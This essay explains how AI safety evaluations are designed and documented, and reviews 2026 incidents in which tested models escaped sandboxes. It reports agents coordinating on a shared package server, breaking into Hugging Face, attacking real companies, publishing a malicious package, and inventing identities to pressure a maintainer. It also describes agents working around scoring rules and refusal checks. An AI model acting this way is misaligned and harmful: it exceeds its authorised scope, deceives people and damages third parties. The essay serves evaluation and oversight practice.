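# Documenting the design choices behind AI safety tests before they run

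## What has to be decided before an AI safety test runs

An AI safety test, or evaluation, is a structured trial of an AI model, meant to show what harm the model could do or how it tends to behave. Developers run these tests before releasing a model and use the results to decide whether to release it and what protections it needs. Government institutes and specialist firms also run their own. The tests include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that yield a score; red-teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers to find weaknesses; and uplift studies, which are controlled trials comparing a group that attempts a risky task with the model's help to a group that uses something else, such as a web search. These categories follow the *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

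Before a test starts, someone has to decide what it measures, which version of the model to use, what the model may access and how to score the results. Even choices that look routine can change the score a lot, and in tests of dangerous abilities they also affect what can go wrong during the test. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has found four tests in which its models accessed the open internet without authorisation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

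### Abilities and tendencies

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally distinguishes between what a model can do (a capability) and what it tends to do (a propensity).

Capabilities and tendencies need different formulas. Exam researchers describe ability with a rising curve. The chance of solving a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a is how steeply the curve rises, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it rises with ability. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that a model can have too much of a tendency as well as too little. They therefore multiply two such curves, one rising past a lower limit and one falling past an upper limit, which leaves a band of good values in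 between. In their example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 gamble is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), and a model that is too reckless or too timid will not choose it.

In a capability test, one clean success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that nobody found the right prompt. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display. Elicitation is the effort to raise performance to match competence through better prompts, extra tools or additional training. A propensity test measures how often a model does something in conditions like those of real use. It usually has no maximum to reach, and a prompt that pushes the model hard can distort the result.

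### The choices in one invented hacking test

Suppose a developer has a new model that is good at programming. Its testers build a fictional company network of a dozen machines and hide a secret string on the payroll server. They give the model control of a receptionist's laptop and tell it to retrieve the string. Security professionals call this a capture-the-flag exercise. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's use of the same format, in which the scenario is fictional, the "flag" is on another machine, and the model may choose its own method.

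The developer first has to decide what the payroll test is for. It may want to know the most the model could do for a skilled criminal, whether the finished product would help one, or whether the model oversteps its instructions when it gets stuck. The same dozen machines could serve any of these purposes, but nearly everything else would be set differently. Testing the most the model could do also requires a specific attacker in mind, and the Frontier Model Forum warns against assuming one with unlimited resources. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, also puts objectives before running and reporting. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises testers to define precisely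 what they are measuring before they start, because the definition limits what they can later claim.

Designers also need to check that the tasks are neither too easy nor impossible. If the fictional company runs old software with famous flaws, every recent model will find the string and the scores will not distinguish between them. If somebody has left the payroll server offline by mistake, every model will score zero. That mistake also makes the test more dangerous, since a model that cannot reach its target may look for another way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in one hacking benchmark had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks its agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. Designers also need to check whether a real website uses the fictional company's name.

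The developer will probably have several versions of the model to choose from. One may be a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safety training. It will attack the payroll server without objecting, so its score reflects skill and not reluctance, but it is also less likely to hold back if the exercise goes wrong. Testing a copy that was compressed to run more cheaply, or running the model on a server with the wrong settings, can lower the score without anyone noticing.

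Safeguards are the filters, monitors and refusal training that limit what a released model will do. Suppose the payroll test runs with all of them on, and a filter blocks the model's first attempt to guess a password. The testers learn that the filter caught that attempt, but not what an attacker could do after getting round the filter or stealing the model, so they can't judge how strong the filter has to be. This is the main reason for reducing safeguards in capability tests, and OpenAI (2026) gave it for running a hacking benchmark without its production classifiers, the programs that stop released models from pursuing high-risk hacking. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for testing a version with almost no safety refusals and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), and still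 treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability.

Anthropic concluded that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did to real organisations during testing. The international network NAAIMES wants testers to record whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice. A single on-or-off entry is a bit coarse, though. A test that measures hacking has to run without a filter that stops hacking, but it can keep a monitor that halts the model when it tries to leave the test environment. Anthropic has since added such a monitor, as it describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

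Testers must also decide how much effort to put into drawing out a model's dangerous capabilities, a process called elicitation. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires state-of-the-art elicitation that matches the abilities of likely misusers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recommends stating that match explicitly and registering it before the test. To imitate a lone amateur, testers might use standard tools for an afternoon, whereas imitating a criminal gang would take custom software and weeks of work. Imitating the gang should produce a higher score, but it also puts a more capable attacker inside the test environment.

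That environment is normally a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a tested model from affecting anything outside it. Isolation comes in degrees, so the payroll machines might have no outside connection, a single channel for installing software, or full internet access. A model with no connection can't look up a manual or download a tool as a real attacker would, so the test may understate the danger. A connected model can reach real computers, and it may also find the answer online, in which case the test overstates its skill. Allowing only a channel for installing software doesn't guarantee containment, since OpenAI's models got out through a flaw in such a service. Anthropic now recommends blocking internet access by default, allowing only a connection to the interface that runs the model, and checking the configuration before every test.

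The prompt also sets limits on the model. If it includes the statement "You do not have internet access" and that is false, the model has a reason to treat any real company it reaches as part of the simulation. Anthropic now recommends an instruction instead, such as "You should not access the internet", plus a list of permitted targets and actions. The instruction still applies if the test environment is misconfigured. However, it may change the result, because a model that obeys the list will not use an unlisted route into a payroll server, even if a criminal would. Heavy-handed wording might also increase evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it may be in a test and can alter its behaviour.

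Testers must also decide how many times to run the test and how long each run may last. Models answer differently from one attempt to the next, so a single run of the payroll test is weak evidence. Length matters at least as much. *More compute, more capability*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks in the institute's hacking suite only when they could use 10 million or more tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated "time horizon" from about 2 hours to 14. (The horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time.) If the payroll break-in would take an expert a full day, a low token limit could make a dangerous model look harmless.

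More runs also make rare accidents more likely. If a model escapes the sandbox in an average of one run in 20,000, the chance of at least one escape is about 0.5% in 100 independent runs and over 99% in 100,000.

The scoring method can affect the reported result nearly as much as the model's skill does. Suppose the model finds the string in 10% of attempts. The testers can report 10%, or they can give it ten attempts, count any success, and report about 65%. The lower figure describes a typical attempt and the higher one describes an attacker who keeps trying, so the right choice depends on the question the test is meant to answer. The testers must also decide whether finding the string is enough to pass. If it is, a model that finds it in a leftover answer file gets credit for a break-in. Stricter scoring has problems too. Some of OpenAI's agents already had the string but wrongly concluded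 that the scoring program also checked how they got it, and they kept attacking real systems for no gain in score.

Last, the testers need rules for when to stop. A single run might end after a set number of tokens, when the model reports that it is stuck, or when a monitor detects it accessing a machine outside the simulated company. The token limit mostly affects the score, while the monitor mostly affects how much harm the run could do. The study as a whole also needs a stopping rule, because testers who can keep adding runs can stop when the average looks good.

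### Two reasons for writing the choices down

Testers can put all of this in a design record, which they write before a test to state the design they chose, the options they considered and their reasons. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), advises evaluators to be explicit about what they measure, how they measure it and why those choices suit the purpose. People want such records for two different reasons, which are easy to confuse.

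One reason to make these decisions in advance is to make the result believable. Suppose the payroll testers try four prompts, three token limits and two scoring rules. That gives them 24 versions of the test, with success rates that might range from 5% to 60%. If they choose which version to report after seeing the scores, an outsider can't tell how much that choice affected the reported rate. Carro, Burnell and colleagues note in *PREP-Eval* that commercial developers have a strong incentive to present their systems in a positive light. In a test of dangerous abilities, a low score usually looks better, so developers may be tempted to give up early on getting the system to succeed.

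The standard remedy is preregistration, in which testers deposit a time-stamped plan of their questions, methods and analysis before anyone sees results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds the score the testers expect and the criteria they will use to decide. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) applied preregistration strictly, committing to its data, 11 configurations and thresholds before the models it would test existed. Elicitation is harder to preregister because testers adjust their methods in light of scores. They can still specify the procedure in advance, even when they can't specify the prompt. NAAIMES, for example, uses a handful of tasks for exploring and roughly 70–80% for tuning, and keeps 20–30% unseen until the final run.

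The other reason is to limit harm. To do this, the team documents its search for other methods that would answer the same question with less hazard, much as animal-research rules require of experimenters. If the payroll team wanted the open internet, it would have to explain why copies of the relevant web pages inside the sandbox would not be enough. It might also have to explain why it needed 100,000 runs and not 1,000. Some questions may not need real machines. In one set of tests, Anthropic had a second language model simulate the response to every action, so the attacks affected no real systems. That seems a good way to learn what a model is willing to do, but it is a weaker way to learn whether a break-in would work, because the simulated responses may not match a real server's.

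Preregistration mainly makes a test's result more credible, while a search for alternatives mainly makes the test safer. A team could preregister a detailed plan for 100,000 unmonitored runs on the open internet with every safeguard off. The time-stamped plan would make its figures more credible but protect nobody. Another team could seal its sandbox perfectly and then publish only the score it liked. The two purposes overlap in places, since a written plan lets colleagues object while the test is still easy to change. NAAIMES includes review and approval of the experiments in its definition of preregistration.

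People disagree about how much of this to require, and there are four main views. The most permissive is that testers should choose their designs freely and explain them in full when they report the results. Supporters of preregistration want testers to file their plan before the first score comes in. A third group would set up a design review committee that includes people who aren't running the test. It could approve a design, demand changes, or reject it if a less hazardous one would answer the same question. Others would rely on sandboxes, monitors and the developer's own internal reviews, arguing that these act directly on the hazard and don't delay urgent testing.

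## Three sets of 2026 incidents in which tests reached real systems

In the first seven months of 2026, models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute attacked computers and people outside the tests. All three organisations were measuring hacking ability and had turned off the filters that normally block hacking. OpenAI allowed its models one narrow channel to the internet, Anthropic believed its models had no connection, and the UK institute deliberately gave its models open access.

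### OpenAI's benchmark and the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks, on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, and on a research prototype that it never meant to release. In each task, the model gets software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained the prototype for persistence and for collaboration between agents, which are copies of a model that each work on a task with tools. The prototype accounted for about 95% of the agents in the later attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and its investigators spent six days at OpenAI.

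The test machines had no direct internet connection. Agents could request software packages from a server inside OpenAI's network, and that server fetched them from outside. OpenAI reasoned that some tests need packages, and that an internal server exposes the test machines less than direct contact with public registries would. OpenAI says the arrangement balanced security and usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they shared the server.

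Agents in training runs had begun leaving notes for each other on that server in May, and some had used it to reach the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this late that month. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The server failed on July 4 under the agents' traffic, and the next day responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the routes it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on July 7, but agents were on the public internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8.

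The restart was probably the most important design decision in the case. OpenAI already had evidence that agents running this benchmark could misuse the package server, but it kept the same basic layout and patched the known holes. This was partly because information had not been shared within the company, and the leaders handling the July incident did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

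METR reports that OpenAI then launched at least tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. About 1,200 of them used a new message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked. Between July 11 and 13 they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13 and announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own test on July 20 and disclosed this in a post the next day, still calling its benchmark environment "highly isolated".

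### Anthropic's unnoticed connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents across six runs. It published them on July 30. Four of the runs used Claude Opus 4.7, one used the more capable Claude Mythos 5, and one used an unreleased research model. All six were capture-the-flag exercises from Irregular, an outside firm that builds and helps run such tests.

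Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and believed this was true. But the machines had a live connection because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and neither knew until the review. Anthropic had also turned off its usual filters and misuse monitoring, although the models kept their safety training. Anthropic accepts that running without those protections is safe only if the test is properly contained, but nobody had checked that the machines were offline.

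Irregular had given one fictional company a name that matched a real website. In four runs, Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching its simulated target and attacked the real company instead. It reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The research model, also unable to reach its target, scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

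The July count was too low. While assembling records for METR in August, Anthropic found transcripts that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then widened the search to hundreds of millions of transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also revised its explanation of the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, largely because the models' written reasoning kept describing the real internet as simulated. By September it no longer took that reasoning at face value, and concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue and had been reckless in pursuing the task. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.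 METR has agreed to investigate them independently for an initial eight weeks.

### The UK institute's open internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, so it did not have a containment failure in the same sense. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test that compared an existing practice network with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. From July 25 to 28, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the worst sequence, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

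Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The Mythos 5 rate, about one run in five, is not directly comparable to Anthropic's much lower rate of six runs in 141,006. The institute counted attempts, including failed ones, in a test where every agent could go online, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins across a much larger and more varied set of runs. The 19 actions are also not independent events, since most were part of one agent's sustained effort.

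AISI allowed internet access to match the conditions of a capable human attacker and to let the agents download tools. It had switched off the developers' filters to see the models' full ability. It says both choices were common practice in the field, which is probably true and helps explain why nobody reconsidered them. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It was already using finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

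The test had no live monitoring. On July 28 the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

### The choices side by side

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen on purpose** | Hacking filters off; no direct internet, but a shared server for packages; very large budgets for some agents | Hacking filters and misuse monitoring off; safety training kept; no internet; open-ended task | Hacking filters off; open internet |
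| **Assumed and not checked** | That the rebuilt server would hold; that the tasks had solutions | That the partner's machines were offline; that the fictional company had no real namesake | That a risk judgement about older models still applied; that the task instructions were correct |
| **Reason given** | To estimate the most the models could do; some tests need packages | To measure what the underlying model could do | To match a capable human attacker; to let agents download tools |
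| **Published sign that alternatives were considered** | A general trade-off between security and usefulness, but no rejected design for this benchmark | None in the July disclosure | An earlier risk judgement, and finer controls in other tests, but no account of why this test went without them |

The bottom row needs care because the organisations wrote these incident reports to explain what went wrong, and there may be internal design documents that the reports don't mention. Still, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI considered loading the packages onto the test machines beforehand, or why it decided against it. The institute's case is the clearest of the three, because its own staff were using the safer controls elsewhere. It now requires testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

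### Broken tasks, long runs and unclear limits

OpenAI asked METR to also investigate whether the nature of the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour, and METR concluded that it had. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into using the intended flaw. An agent given an impossible task starts looking for ways to cheat. Because the tasks involve existing software, it often tries to download another version or find instructions online, which leads it to the package server.

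That estimate is well above the 22% of tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. One possible reason for the gap is that OpenAI's scoring program did not check which flaw a model had used, so a model could get credit for a task that was impossible by the intended route.

METR's explanation is plausible, but it is based on reading transcripts, not on an experiment. OpenAI had restricted access to the prototype, so METR could not rerun it on a version of the benchmark without the impossible tasks. METR also had to rely on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. METR found that the agents' work was often unreliable.

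Broken tasks also appear to have contributed to the other two cases. Two of Anthropic's three July incidents began when a model could not reach its simulated target. In the January incident, the model tried to abandon the task, could not, and then broke into outside systems. At the UK institute, an error in some runs made the agent think that no permitted solution existed. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* explains that the error had marked the intended entry point as off limits. However, the institute saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed, so broken tasks can't fully explain it.

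Besides checking that every task can be solved, testers could give the model a way to stop. OpenAI lists the lack of a "safe exit" from difficult tasks among the main causes of its incident. In a capability test, however, a model with an exit might give up on something it could have done, and its score would then understate the danger.

Run length presents a similar conflict. OpenAI gave some agents far more reasoning tokens than its products allow, to find the upper limit of their ability. Its technical report shows that agents with larger budgets were more likely to probe the sandbox and join the message board. Anthropic's incidents also happened in long runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Shorter runs would be safer but would miss the abilities that the UK institute saw only with high token limits.

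ExploitGym was meant to measure agents working alone, so letting thousands of them share a server added danger without improving the measurement. METR found that the agents on the message board together reached several milestones that a single agent probably could not have.

The instructions given to agents differed across the three sets of incidents. OpenAI's agents had a clear rule to use only the specified flaw and a warning that they would otherwise fail the task. They discussed the rule at length and put enormous effort into getting round it. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents stated which systems were in scope. The prompt from the UK's AISI listed permitted and forbidden networks, according to Chaos Labs, but it did not cover how agents could use the public internet or rule out deceiving people. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI's technical report identifies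 five possible contributing factors, and that the agents had no explicit list of prohibited online behaviour. AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such a list.

Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. Later replays of the incidents give this only partial support. Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. But The Indian Express reports in *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* that when researchers in the UK institute's follow-up repeatedly edited Mythos 5's summary of its own progress to state that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, the rate of attacks did not fall. When Anthropic replayed the same incident from one point in the transcript,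 Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, against 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The protection a written limit gives therefore depends heavily on the model, and testers often don't know how a new model will treat one until they have run the test.

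## What developers record today, and the case for reporting after the test

The incident reports exist because something went wrong. When a test goes as planned, outsiders usually learn about it from a system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe how it tested the model and what it found. System cards (also called model cards or model reports) come out after most of the testing is over. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, for instance, OpenAI promised to publish more detail about its safety testing in the system card at launch.

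A few outsiders see more than the public does. METR assessed a new Anthropic model before its release in September 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes METR's findings. Anthropic had given METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also used a source that it could not disclose. Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports, but the public version omits many of the company's measurements of how fast AI is speeding up its research.

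### Two system cards from September 2026

Anthropic's card came out on September 1. It covers one model in two forms, Fable 5.1 with stricter safeguards and Mythos 5.1 with looser ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later. For the tests described below, both companies usually explain why they chose a design, but they say much less about which designs they rejected or when they settled on a plan.

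Anthropic gives one of its fuller explanations for a test of biological skill. The model receives RNA sequences with scores from an unnamed experiment, predicts the scores of other sequences, and designs new ones to score as high as possible. Under the heading "Rationale", Anthropic explains that sequence design is an early step in many routes to a biological weapon, so a strong result is a necessary but insufficient sign of danger. It reports that the model gets eight attempts, each limited to two hours of tool use and one million tokens, and is compared with 57 people whom a partner company has tested since 2018. It also sets the 75th percentile of those people and the best of them as two marks for a notable result.

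Anthropic also explains a change to this test. Its earlier cards reported the correlation between predicted and true scores over all sequences, and the score of the single best design. It later found that two other measures separated recent models better: the correlation on the top 5% of sequences, and the median score of the model's designs. It now reports the newer measures but still applies its marks to the old ones, for consistency with earlier cards. This works a little like preregistration, because a reader can check an older card to see whether Anthropic moved the marks to suit the new model.

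Publishing results from both versions of a changed test can also show how much the change mattered. Anthropic updated its copy of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems, so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55 on the new version, but Opus 5 led 0.59 to 0.56 on the old one. Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter, and both models scored far above the human experts' average of 0.221 on both versions. Still, a reader who saw only the new results could not have known that the ranking depended on the version used.

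Anthropic also gives reasons for dropping old tests. It plans to retire one in which a model designs DNA fragments to evade gene-synthesis companies' screening, because it increasingly doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work biologically. It did not run several automated tests of AI research skill because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. These explanations are useful, but they concern tests that Anthropic has dropped or plans to drop. A design record would also cover the options that testers weighed for the tests they did run. For example, Anthropic ran its hacking tests with safeguards off because the model's underlying ability matters most to its risk assessment and because vetted users can access that ability. That explanation doesn't address whether an escape monitor could have stayed on.

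It is harder to check how developers interpret results. In a test of running online influence campaigns, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of risk. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and because the targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sensible, but the simulated targets were part of the design from the start. Anthropic could therefore have stated beforehand that a high score would show little, and its summary of the result doesn't make clear whether it did.

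OpenAI says more about when it built its tests. One test measures how often an agent tries to get round a second model's refusal to let it run a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI built this test after it finished training Astra, so Astra could not have been trained on it. OpenAI built another test in response to the Hugging Face attack. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second hidden string in the surrounding test software as bait. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the bait in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none, although OpenAI cautions that this is limited evidence about other situations.

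A model can't have learned the answers to a test created after its training, but testers may still have adjusted the test after seeing scores. In a third test, an agent finds a simulated message board with instructions to do something improper, such as disclosing private information. OpenAI describes the test as "repeatedly revised" to bring out this behaviour, but its description of the test doesn't cover the earlier versions. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. If OpenAI revised the test while watching Sol, the final version would suit Sol's weaknesses, and part of Astra's advantage would come from those revisions. OpenAI gives a similar caution elsewhere in the card about a set of prompts that attacker models had written to defeat its older models.

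| Test | Reason for the design | Other designs | When the developer fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: RNA sequences | Sequence design is an early step towards many weapons | Old and new measures explained; no rejected design | Marks carried over from earlier cards |
| OpenAI: refused command | To see how a model reacts to a block | None given | After training; no date relative to first scores |
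| OpenAI: bait in hacking tasks | To see whether training against cheating carries over | None given | After the Hugging Face attack; no date relative to first scores |
| OpenAI: message board | To bring out unwanted contact between agents | Revisions mentioned but not described | Not stated |

Both companies date the corrections they make after publication. Six days after its card came out, OpenAI clarified which tests it had built after training, and on September 22 it corrected health scores from a misconfigured test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its June models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, has a similar log, including a correction to the effort setting at which Fable 5 did best on one benchmark. These logs track changes to the document. A log of changes to the message-board test would have shown what OpenAI changed and which scores it had seen by then.

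### What the European code and the California act ask for

Two sets of rules now affect these documents: the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, under the European Union's AI Act, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company complies with both. It serves as the company's official account of how it manages catastrophic risks under the California act, and as the public summary of a separate safety and security framework under the European code. The risks it covers include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic has a similar document for the same two sets of rules.

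Part of the plan for a test exists in advance. OpenAI chooses performance levels that would indicate a model may have reached a new tier of risk, then compares the model's scores with them before release. It makes a "holistic judgment" that weighs these results alongside expert red-teaming, outside evaluations and the soundness of the test methods. If it accepts the remaining risk, it records why, along with foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold.

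OpenAI reports the results in a Safety and Security Model Report, which is a "transparency report" under the California act, and publishes details in system cards or similar documents. For models under the European rules, it updates the report when it has reasonable grounds to think something has seriously undermined its case for accepting the risk. It also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It can skip an update if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

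OpenAI does not list a record of rejected test designs among its duties under either regime. The documents it describes cover how it assessed a risk, what it found and why it accepted the remaining risk. Most likely, neither regime requires a record of rejected designs. OpenAI wrote its account to show that it complies, so it would have had good reason to mention such a record if it thought either regime required one, though the rules themselves would be stronger evidence. The written justification is the closest to such a record, but it concerns the risks from the model, and a developer could probably provide it in full without explaining why a test needed internet access.

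Some models also fall outside the framework, which applies to models that OpenAI has released and, for certain risks, to models it uses internally. The research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so no launch would have prompted a system card for it. OpenAI has since required alignment tests before staff can use Astra models, which should create some record before release, though not necessarily a public one.

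The framework also includes a general statement that OpenAI runs models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections by default. OpenAI published this statement about six weeks before its agents reached the internet through the package server in July. It fits the benchmark's setup quite well, but outsiders could not have learned from it that thousands of agents would share one server, so they could not have asked whether the agents needed to.

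### STREAM and how existing reports score

Researchers outside government have written more demanding standards. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological ability, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a full point for meeting the fuller version. The information must be in the model report itself. A developer may keep a hazardous detail private if it shares the detail with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party vouches for it in the report.

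Several criteria concern design choices. Developers should state which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether they set those ranges before or after the run. They should explain any departure from the method a test's designers recommend. They should also name the active safeguards, describe how they developed their prompts, and give a reason if they have no human comparison group. To get full credit on another criterion, they must state what evidence would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered that interpretation beforehand.

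McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented laboratory test. The developer registers in advance that a score under 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, because novices score 60% and answering multiple-choice questions is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A higher score would be only minor evidence of danger and would call for more testing. Having written this down, the developer can't later decide that 55% was worrying or 65% was reassuring without readers noticing.

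The STREAM criterion closest to a record of alternatives is the one on testing conditions. Developers must either report how the model performed under major variations, such as different safeguards or tools, or state that they tried none. The criterion is partly meant to discourage testers from reporting only the condition that suits them. Anthropic's September card has a good example, a test in which the model predicts whether altered virus shells will assemble correctly. Anthropic ran the test with five combinations of software and training data and published all five results. Its threshold for a notable result applied to only one combination, in which the model had to rely on its own knowledge.

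That criterion still covers only variations that testers ran. None of the 28 criteria covers designs that testers considered and rejected, or evidence that a safer test would not have been adequate. This is partly because of the subject matter, since a written question about virology is unlikely to compromise a server. McCaslin and colleagues go further in their preliminary advice on uplift studies. They recommend disclosing how the testers chose the task and why they chose their measurements, and they suggest sending the plan to an ethics board. They note that a study may have participants make a harmless substance instead of a dangerous one, though this makes the study somewhat less realistic.

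STREAM also grades only the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for a badly designed test if it described the test well enough for outsiders to see the flaws.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts graded most of the tests independently, settled disagreements as a group, and sent the grades to the companies for comment. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each met wholly or partly by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. Individual tests met fewer criteria. One o3 test met 11 of the 20 that applied and another met 8 of 22. No Opus 4 test met more than 11 of 23, and no Gemini test met more than 5 of 19.

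The criteria that no developer met included full details of elicitation and a concrete statement of what would have changed the developer's conclusion. A design record would especially need both. The statement should not be hard to supply, because OpenAI already set thresholds internally and Anthropic published one for each benchmark. Reed and colleagues recommend that developers publicly register an indicative, non-binding set of results that would signal higher risk.

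All three reports came out before STREAM, so the grades describe what developers chose to report without it. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and the rationales in Anthropic's September 2026 card are consistent with that. The 2025 grades are therefore not a good measure of current reporting.

### A wider audit of published results

*Evaluation Cards*, from a research network called the EvalEval Coalition, examines reporting on all kinds of benchmarks. It draws 730 recommendations from 52 papers on evaluation practice and sorts them into five stages. The design stage includes registering a test's development and design in advance. The next stage, before the test runs, covers the protocol, pilot runs, and precautions against contamination (test questions ending up in a model's training data). In principle, this framework covers much of what a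 design record would.

The coalition's working tool covers less. It gathers information automatically from public databases and benchmark documentation, and leaves preregistration systems to record pilots, mid-run changes and commitments made before a run. The coalition explains that such decisions often have no published trace, and that making testers fill in extra forms has limited the use of earlier schemes. This is probably the right choice for a tool that covers thousands of models, but it means a card can be complete even if nobody wrote a plan.

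Even the easier items are often missing. The coalition ran the tool on about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The median benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in. Where a developer and an outside party both reported on the same test, the outside parties had filled in 16.6% of the settings and the developers had filled in none.

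These figures probably understate how much developers write down, because they include many benchmarks unrelated to safety and an automatic tool may miss details in a long system card. They still suggest that an outsider who wants to compare many results will not find the details in a usable form.

### What reporting afterwards does well

One response to such thin records is to demand better reports and otherwise let testers work as they like. Testing a new model involves a lot of exploration, and some of the best ideas come late. For example, OpenAI designed, built and ran its bait test within eight weeks of the Hugging Face attack, and a rule that fixed the list of tests in June would have excluded it. Anthropic didn't learn that its newer measures for the RNA test were more informative until it had results.

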